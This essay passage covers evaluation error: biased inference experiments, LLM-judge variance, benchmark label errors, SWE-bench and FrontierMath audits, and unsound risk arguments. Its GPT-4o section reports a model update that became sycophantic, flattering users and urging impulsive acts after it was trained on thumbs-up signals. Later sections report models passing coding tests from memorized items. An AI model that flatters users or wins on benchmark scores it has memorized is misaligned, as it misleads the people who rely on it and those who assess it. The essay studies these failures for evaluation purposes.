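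*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) describes those experiments and reports one that Johnson ran for the US Army. He gave 22 soldiers, newly trained to interpret aerial images, a series of problems about two urns of coloured balls. One urn held mostly red balls, and the other held mostly blue balls in the same proportion. Somebody tossed a coin to pick an urn and drew balls from it, and an "agent" reported the colours. The soldiers knew how often each agent told the truth, which ranged from 60 to 100 percent of the time. They had to say which urn the balls had more likely come from and give the odds in its favour.

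The correct odds fall quickly as the agent becomes less reliable. If the red urn is 95 percent red and a truthful agent reports one red ball, the odds in favour of the red urn are 19 to 1. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, and at 60 percent they are only 1.4 to 1. The drop is smaller when the evidence is weaker. With an urn that is 75 percent red, the odds fall from 3 to 1 with a truthful agent to 2.3 to 1 with the 90 percent agent.

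The soldiers chose the wrong urn only once in 1,320 problems, but they were much worse at estimating the odds. Twenty of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed said that they had worked out odds from the balls and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. For the single red ball and the 60 percent agent, that rule reduces the odds from 19 to 1 to 11.4 to 1, which is still about eight times the correct odds. The rule assumes that a 60 percent agent provides 60 percent as much information as a truthful one. But with only two colours, an agent who is right half the time provides no information, so one who is right 60 percent of the time provides very little.

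Even so, most of the soldiers' odds were too cautious, because they underestimated how strong the evidence from several balls of the same colour was. This mistake worked against their other one, so the odds mostly moved closer to the correct ones as the agents became less reliable. At the lowest reliability, the odds were generally too extreme. Johnson's results show overconfidence only for the least reliable sources, although writing on intelligence analysis has since used them to support the broader claim that people who discount a doubtful report still end up overconfident.

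The evidence that longer chains of inference make people overconfident is more direct. In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) gave 18 soldiers 24 problems that asked them to estimate what type of army division they were facing. The soldiers had information about the division itself, about one of its battalions, or only about a company within a battalion. The more steps there were between the information and the division, the more extreme their estimates were relative to the correct ones. This is what we would expect if people carry too much certainty from each step to the next.

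These were small experiments with artificial problems, and the soldiers had exact probabilities, which working analysts never get. An analyst with vaguer information could easily do worse, or could be more careful because the uncertainty is obvious. Johnson and Halpin recommended that people judge each link of a chain and that a computer combine the judgements. In a trial with an imaginary border crisis, intelligence officers who used such a system identified the enemy's actual plan earlier than those who didn't. But the experimenters had supplied the estimates for the intermediate steps, which they warned might have biased the comparison. The proposal does fit Schum and Martin's finding that people judged the details of evidence consistently but mishandled the evidence as a whole.

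### Language models as judges

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models instead. One model answers a set of questions, and a second model, the judge, marks each answer as safe or unsafe, or picks the better of two. The judge can mark thousands of answers in an afternoon without fatigue, but its marks still have bias and variance, and many published margins of error leave out part of the variance.

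The usual margin of error comes from the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the average that repeated measurements would settle on. For N answers whose scores have a standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√N. This accounts for chance variation in which questions were chosen for the test, but not for the choice of judge, because the same judge scored every answer.

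*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a fuller account called total evaluation error. Messing adapted the name from survey research, where statisticians treat every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. The account includes variation from the questions, the wording of the judge's instructions, the choice of judge, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. It also includes variation between repeated runs with identical settings, and variation from combinations of these factors, such as a judge that is unusually strict about one kind of question.

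To estimate the parts, Messing has several judges mark the same answers under several wordings and temperatures, several times each. He then fits a statistical model that divides the total variance among the sources. The last step is to predict how the error would change under a different design. In simplified form, with N questions, M judges and V wordings,

variance of the average ≈ (question variance)/N + (judge variance)/M + (wording variance)/V + smaller terms for combinations and repeats

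Adding questions shrinks the first term but not the second or third. Suppose the questions contribute a standard error of 1 point and the choice of a single judge contributes 2. The true standard error is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2 points, while the usual formula gives 1. If the developer uses four times as many questions, the usual formula gives 0.5, but the true figure only falls to about 2.1. The developer has spent four times the money, and the true error is now about four times the reported one, up from about twice.

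In two of Messing's applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. The safety application used 141 answers from four language models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. The judges agreed about most of the answers, and 94 percent of the answers counted as safe. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a refusal was good enough in borderline cases.

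The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the safety score. Disagreement between judges about particular answers added 16.7 percent, and differences in how particular wordings affected each judge added 12.4 percent. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5 percent. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Running every combination he tried would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5 percent.

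The problem also appeared in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Messing had judges rate 4,676 of these comparisons and took the average over all his judges and wordings as the right value. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the right value 95 times in 100. With a single judge and a single wording, the intervals did reasonably well at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 they contained it only 78 percent of the time. This is a failure to predict what other judges would have said. Averaging also improved agreement with the human voters. On a five-point scale, the averaged ratings agreed with the voter in 72.5 percent of comparisons, against 67.0 percent for a single judge.

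Random error of this kind can turn into bias when somebody picks the best result. If a developer submits many versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, luck will tend to inflate that score. Messing estimates that a developer could gain about 56 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale by doing this with 27 versions, the number tried there before one real launch, if a single judge scored them using a single wording. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the gain to 32 points. With human voting on the same comparisons, the gain would be 45 points.

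How much the figure of 53 to 70 percent matters depends on what the score is for. The corrected error allows for the possibility that someone else might have chosen a different judge. A developer who only wants to know how one particular panel of judges scores a model can use a smaller margin, and Messing acknowledges that his intervals are too wide for that purpose. Most readers of a safety score, though, want to know about the model, and for them the choice of judge is incidental. The study used only three judges, so its estimate of how much judges differ is rough, although the share of variance due to judges stayed between 68 and 83 percent when any one of them was dropped. The organisation behind AILuminate paid Messing's salary for the work, but the finding does not favour its benchmark.

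Messing's method measures how much judges' scores vary, so it cannot detect a bias they all share, such as mistaking politeness for safety. Similar judges often make the same mistakes. Correcting a score for a judge's known mistakes requires a set of answers that people have marked reliably by other means.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The main source is OpenAI's own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes in unusual detail how human judgements entered at each stage.

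OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using a combination of reward signals to score the model's answers. For this update, it added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a better one that doesn't. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

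OpenAI's finished model generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though people at the company had discussed the risk before. None of the tests required for release measured it.

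The people responsible for the release therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease, and they decided to launch on the basis of the users' reactions. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now calls the decision to launch "the wrong call".

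User ratings are a measuring instrument biased towards agreeable answers. OpenAI used them to train the model and then used users' reactions to test it. A larger A/B test would have reduced the random error in the result but not the bias, and might have made the managers more confident in the wrong conclusion. The test also measured people's first impressions of behaviour whose harm may take longer to appear. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

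There were fewer testers and their judgements were imprecise, but they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and not simply rating how much they enjoyed it. The managers didn't act on the testers' concern, which at the time was only a complaint about tone. Testers who talk to every new model probably find something slightly off in many that turn out fine. OpenAI's account, which it published a week after the release and describes as an early assessment, doesn't give the number of such false alarms.

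OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. The new tests address a known fault. Blocking releases over behaviour could also catch faults that nobody has yet thought to measure, but it relies on the testers' judgement, whose bias and variance are unknown. To estimate them, OpenAI would have to record the testers' doubts before every release, including the releases that go well, and compare those doubts with what happens afterwards.

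## When the acceptance test is wrong

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update may have been accurate about what they measured, but none of them measured sycophancy. An acceptance test can mislead the people who rely on it in five main ways:

- Some reference answers are wrong, so a system loses marks for being right and gains them for making the same mistake.
- The check rejects valid solutions, for example because it demands one particular wording.
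- The check accepts bad solutions, usually because it covers only part of the task.
- The test leaves out cases that the system will meet in use, as OpenAI's did.
- The system saw some of the test items during training and can pass by remembering the answers.

Overly strict checks lower scores, while lax checks and memorized answers raise them. These errors can offset each other, so a test with several of them can produce a believable score.

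### Scoring the bridge model

Suppose the bridge agency tests its model on 10,000 bridges, of which 1,000 are defective. The agency uses its inspectors' verdicts as the reference answers. The inspectors caught 800 of the defective bridges and wrongly flagged 450 of the 9,000 sound ones. Suppose also that their mistakes follow visible features. For example, they overlook cracks on freshly painted bridges and flag sound bridges with rust stains. A model can learn these habits from photographs.

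A model that copies the inspectors exactly, including their mistakes, scores 100 percent. A perfect detector, which flags all 1,000 defective bridges and no others, disagrees with the inspectors about 200 + 450 = 650 bridges, so it scores 93.5 percent.

| | Copier | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 100% | 93.5% |
| Defective bridges missed | 200 | 0 |
| Sound bridges flagged | 450 | 0 |

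With a pass mark of 95 percent, the agency would reject the perfect detector and give its crews the copier. The testers would report that the perfect detector misses 36 percent of defects, because the inspectors recorded defects on 1,250 bridges and it flags only 800 of them.

This result assumes that a model can learn the inspectors' mistakes. If the inspectors made the same number of mistakes at random, no model could predict them, so none would have an expected score above 93.5 percent. The perfect detector would then rank first, although its score would still understate its accuracy. If half of the mistakes followed visible features, a model that copied that half and was otherwise perfect would score 96.75 percent. Copying mistakes therefore raises a model's score whenever any of them are systematic, and a model trained on the same inspectors' labels will tend to copy them anyway.

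### Correcting a score for known mistakes

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. They often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the correction works when a language model is the judge.

The correction uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real defects that the judge reports (1 minus the miss rate), and specificity is the share of sound cases that the judge passes (1 minus the false-alarm rate). The earlier formula for recorded defects links the share of defects that the judge reports, here called p, to the true share, θ. Solving it for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

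θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The inspectors have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and they reported defects in 1,250 of 10,000 bridges, so p is 0.125. The estimate is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10, which is the true share. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which bridges the inspectors got wrong.

To estimate the inspectors' sensitivity and specificity, the agency needs trustworthy answers for a sample of cases, called a calibration sample. Suppose it picks a further 500 bridges at random and has engineers scan every weld. Only about 50 of the bridges will be defective, and the estimate of sensitivity will be based on those alone. The corrected share of defective bridges would then have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, according to the variance formula Chen and colleagues give. The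 agency would get a more precise estimate, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, if it ignored the inspectors and just counted the defective bridges among the 500 scanned.

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, gives a more precise estimate from the same sample. The agency starts from the inspectors' figure of 12.5 percent and subtracts the average amount by which they overstated defects on the scanned bridges. The standard error is about 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, this method always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and they find the same in simulations.

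In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to fix the approach that models the judge's mistakes by estimating the judge's error rates and the system's failure rate together, while keeping the error rates within a range that the trusted answers make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that treat all cases alike. A version that first groups cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few trusted answers. But if the range excludes the judge's real error rates, it introduces bias.

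Rogan–Gladen is attractive in practice because a developer can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for many systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether this is safe. That depends on the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the estimated rates when the judge is weak.

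Reuse also requires the judge to make the same kinds of mistake about every system, and this fails in the bridge example if we treat the inspectors as a judge who marks each model's verdicts right or wrong. They mark all the copier's verdicts as right, including the 650 that are wrong. For the copier, J is therefore 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the formula would require dividing by zero, and we can't recover the copier's true accuracy from the inspectors' marks.

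Fiedler found a milder form of this in practice when he compared two language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of academic knowledge. When one judge marked the biology answers, J was about 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using the same calibration for both models could rank the less accurate one higher with high confidence. The estimates were much better in mathematics, where J was higher and differed less between the models. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before relying on a shared correction, though this reduces the saving from sharing.

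### Wrong labels in ten famous test sets

Before language models became common judges, most machine learning tests compared a system's answers with labels that people had supplied. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they used a program to flag items whose recorded label looked much less likely than another. The likelihoods came from a model that hadn't been trained on the item's label.

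Five online workers then looked at each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they looked at a random sample of the flagged items. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

These errors made up at least 3.3 percent of labels on average across the ten sets. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 percent in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In ImageNet it was 5.8 percent, but that counts only errors the program flagged. Experts checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures and found label problems in 16 percent, which suggests a rate nearer 20 percent for the whole set. In more than half of those cases, both the recorded label and another one fitted the picture, so many of the "errors" arose because the test allowed only one answer.

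The researchers also looked for models that behaved like the copier. They ranked 34 models on the ImageNet pictures for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large model, came first when scored against the original, wrong labels, but 29th when scored against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the patterns in people's labelling mistakes. They also raise the possibility that designers had chosen the newer models' features partly by their scores on this test.

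The size of the reversal is open to doubt. The program that picked out suspect ImageNet labels relied on a ResNet-50 model, so the corrected pictures are ones where a ResNet already tended to favour a different label. This probably inflated the rankings of ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and the closely related ResNet-18. The result is still evidence that some models reproduce labelling errors, since NASNet gave the wrong labels more often than the other models.

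### SWE-bench and its human-screened version

Some newer tests replace labels with automated checks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well AI systems repair software, using problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a system receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair. It then has to change the code so that it passes two sets of checks, which the system never sees. The first set failed before the original repair and passed after it, so it should show whether the system has solved the problem. The second set passed both before and after, so it should show whether the system has broken anything else.

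Programmers wrote these tests to go with one particular fix, so the tests can reject other sensible fixes. One task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, described a setting that had no effect. The tests passed only if the code gave a warning with an exact wording. The project's members had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the system couldn't read, so a sensible fix would almost certainly fail.

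OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's makers to remove such tasks. It asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers for each task. It dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 percent of them. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original test to 33.2 percent on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing faulty tasks explains at least part of the gain.

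The screening mainly targeted faults that make a task unfairly hard. The developers had to say whether the description was too vague and whether the checks would reject valid solutions. They could also report checks that were too easy to satisfy, but only in a space for other comments, so these were more likely to remain.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent by early 2026, up from 74.9 percent six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. The company audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

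They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks, although each task had passed an earlier screening by three developers. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the checks required a detail that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the checks covered features that nobody had asked for. One task, for example, came from a repair that had fixed three problems, but its description mentioned only one. Systems that fixed that problem failed the checks for the other two.

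This figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Unfair checks would be concentrated in such tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. It didn't cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Those probably include fewer over-strict checks, but they could include many lax ones that let wrong solutions pass, which an audit of failures would not find.

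If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the checks required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's model did so for one task given only the task's identification code. So the models had seen some of the test during training, but we can't tell from this how many points any of them gained.

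Memorization distorts results most when the check is too strict. A programmer who solves the problem independently will fail, while a system that has memorized the original repair can pass. On such tasks, a higher score may reflect more exposure to the test rather than better programming.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also adopted the test for its public dashboard. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the test as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

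The best score on this test rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and in July OpenAI published an audit of it too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the checks and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the whole set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation.

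These percentages refer to the whole test, but nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The true share could be higher, because a filter can miss many faults, as the expert check of ImageNet showed. However, the engineers knew that the tasks they reviewed were suspect, and they could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view, which may have made them more inclined to find a fault.

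*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of every task, estimates that 15 to 24 percent are unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate also includes tasks with lax checks, which are broken but easy to pass. The agents put these at 4.1 percent of the test, and the engineers at 9.4 percent. Without them, OpenAI's two counts fall to roughly 23 and 25 percent, so the audits disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

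A best score of 80.3 percent is odd for a test with 30 percent of its tasks broken, because no score could exceed 70 percent if every broken task were impossible. At least ten points of the best score must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of those points could be due to lax checks, and others to lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI found some evidence that models remembered tasks from this test, but less than it found for SWE-bench Verified.

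By then the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI named no replacement this time. Both tests took their tasks from the history of software projects, where descriptions and checks were written for colleagues who could ask questions, and OpenAI blames much of the trouble on this. It wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing AI. Tests built in other ways may have a different share of faults. OpenAI also has an interest in the results, because the tests it audits score its own products.

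### Errors in FrontierMath

Writing problems specially for a test does not guarantee that the test is sound either. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems for the collection, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that when Epoch first released the collection, it estimated that 7 percent of the problems were faulty.

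In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. In an update dated 12 June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350 and six times its first estimate of about 7 percent.

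Epoch reviewed every problem in its own test, so 42 percent is closer to a true error rate than the 59.4 percent for SWE-bench Verified. We can't infer much from it about other mathematics tests. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the faults. Epoch corrected or removed 38 percent of the problems in its hardest tier, which the fewest people can check, and 43 percent of those in the others.

FrontierMath has also raised concerns about test items seen in advance, because OpenAI paid for it and has access to most of the material. OpenAI has all 290 problems in the easier tiers, but Epoch AI holds back the solutions to 53 of them. In the hardest tier, Epoch holds back 20 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the easier tiers GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of the others. But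 in the hardest tier it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI has and 55 percent of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison gives no clear sign that the model benefited from OpenAI's access, but with only 20 problems held back in the hardest tier, it could easily miss a modest advantage.

### Rankings and pass marks

Many researchers would reply that tests like these still serve their main purpose of showing which system is best, and there is good evidence for this. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels across the whole ImageNet test, the ranking of models hardly changed. Correcting FrontierMath raised scores but also left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a Backlist news digest that relays Epoch's announcements.

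A test with bad items can still rank systems correctly, because a bad item often affects every system's score equally. Suppose 30 percent of a test's items are impossible. A system that solves 90 percent of the sound items then scores 63 percent, and one that solves 80 percent scores 56 percent. The better system still comes first, but the gap shrinks from ten points to seven, so the test needs more items to tell the two apart.

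This argument fails when the faults favour particular systems, as with a copier or a system that has memorised the answers. The share of faulty items matters too. In Northcutt and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, only about 3 percent of the items were mislabelled pictures with a clear correction. They calculated that at about 9 percent, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 would still lead on the original labels.

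An acceptance test needs accurate scores as well as a correct ranking, because it compares each score with a pass mark. The system that solves 90 percent of the sound items would fail a test with a pass mark of 80 percent. That may only waste a good product, but the consequences are worse when a low score counts as reassurance, as in tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI uses coding tests as part of the evidence for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 60 percent. A model that solves 80 percent of the sound items would score 56 percent and be released without them, and no one could detect the mistake from the ranking.

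FrontierMath shows how much errors in a test can lower a score. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on the easier tiers, where about 43 percent of the problems had errors. If every one of those errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the highest possible score was about 57 percent, and the model had solved nearly nine in ten of the sound problems. The true figure was probably lower, since some errors may not have affected the marking. But someone who read the score as a measure of ability could have concluded that the model was unable to solve half of these problems. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70 percent of FrontierMath, even with repeated attempts. Faulty problems may account for much of the rest.

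The bridge agency would do better to spend money scanning some of the 650 bridges on which the two models disagree than to lower its pass mark from 95 to 90 percent. On each of those bridges one model must be right and the other wrong, so even 20 scans would show which model to trust. The lower mark would allow for the inspectors' mistakes and let the perfect detector pass, but the copier would pass too.

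## When the analysis behind the test is wrong

The bridge agency could scan every weld in its test set, correct every reference answer and still draw the wrong conclusion if its analyst misjudged which mistakes matter. The analyst might assume that inspectors, who visit every bridge once in two years, will soon catch whatever the model misses. A missed crack then counts as a minor fault, and a test of overall agreement looks good enough. But if some cracks can make a bridge unsafe within months, the test should have measured how often the model misses those cracks. Interpreting the score afterwards takes a further analysis with its own assumptions.

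A mistaken analysis is usually harder to notice than a wrong label. The agency has thousands of labels and can check a sample of them, but it has only one argument for what the test should measure.

### The chance that an argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt this figure. It holds only if the report's argument is sound, and no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The laws of probability give

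P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that even then the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The sum is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

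The 1 in 1,000 chance of an unsound argument is a guess, but Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that the true chance is higher. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that top journals attract. Many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. Ord and colleagues concede, however, that physicists may make fewer errors than biomedical researchers.

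The correction is only worth making for very small probabilities. An extra 1 in 100,000 raises a risk of 10 percent to only 10.001 percent, but it doubles a risk of 0.001 percent. The stakes also have to be high, since an extra one in a million chance of a house fire would not change anyone's plans.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument about risk usually applies a general theory, builds a model of the particular case, and calculates a result. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers take a theory of gravity, decide which bodies to include and what positions and masses to give them, and then compute the orbits. Ord and colleagues split the probability that an argument is sound in the same way:

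P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

They write "adequate" because a theory that is false in general can still be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's often is. If the three probabilities were 0.999, 0.99 and 0.98, the probability that the argument is sound would be about 0.97, and most of the doubt would come from the arithmetic.

Even professionals make mistakes in arithmetic. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Studies in hospitals suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1 to 2 percent of the time. Ord and colleagues estimate a lower rate for risk analysts, 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations, because analysts have more time to check their work. However, dosing errors are weak evidence about how often people make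 errors in physics.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a bad model. Its designers understood the physics and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failure of theory. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the planet.

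Each kind of error needs a different check. A second team repeating the arithmetic might well have saved the spacecraft, but it would have reproduced Kelvin's answer because his mistake was in his assumptions.

### Thirty steps to a safe collider

In the 1990s some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, might create strangelets. These are hypothetical clumps of matter that could, if they were stable and had the wrong electric charge, convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and colleagues argued that if collisions could make dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays colliding in space would already be making them. Magnetic fields would slow some of these strangelets down, newly forming stars would absorb them, and stars would then explode more often than astronomers observe. From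 this they calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk. With their own figure of 1 in 1,000 for a simple calculation, it would be about 3 percent.

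The 0.3 percent is the chance of a mistake somewhere, not the chance of disaster, and it assumes that mistakes in different steps are unrelated. Treating it as P(not A) also assumes that any mistake invalidates the conclusion. Many mistakes would only change the answer by a factor of two or so, and the collider would still look safe. But the reported bound was so low that even a small chance of disaster given a mistake would be enough to exceed it. With a 0.3 percent chance of error, the second term of the formula stays below two in a billion only if P(X | not A) is below about 1 in 1.5 million.

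The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out misstated probabilities in versions of the 1999 paper and in Brookhaven's own safety report. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, a team led by Busza had written another RHIC safety paper and revised it after Kent's criticism. The new version put the risk at no worse than 1 in 50,000 on the team's most conservative assumptions, and the team no longer tried to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

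In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a subtler gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of cosmic rays. But observers can only exist on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if planets were often destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form, and still found that the risk was very low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

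### Does doubt always raise a small estimate?

Doubt about a report's analysis should raise the estimate of a very small risk, even though a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated. If a report gives a probability of one in a billion, the true figure can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it could be higher by a thousand or a million times that amount. The average of the possibilities is therefore higher than the reported figure. For an event that a report calls almost certain, doubt lowers the estimate for the same reason.

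*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, gives the more general rule that doubt about an argument pulls us back towards our prior, the probability we would have given without the argument. Its example is an election model that makes the incumbent's victory all but certain. If the model contains a bug, we know only what we knew before we saw it, which might be that the race is even. Similarly, if we think a safety argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, it can reduce our prior estimate of a disaster by a factor of about a hundred at most, even if the argument itself gives odds of one in 10²⁰.

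The essay adds that doubt raises a small estimate only when some argument has pushed that estimate well below the prior. A ticket in a lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance of winning. The draw might be rigged, but nobody has more reason to think it rigged for this ticket than for any other, so the prior was already one in a billion and the figure needn't rise.

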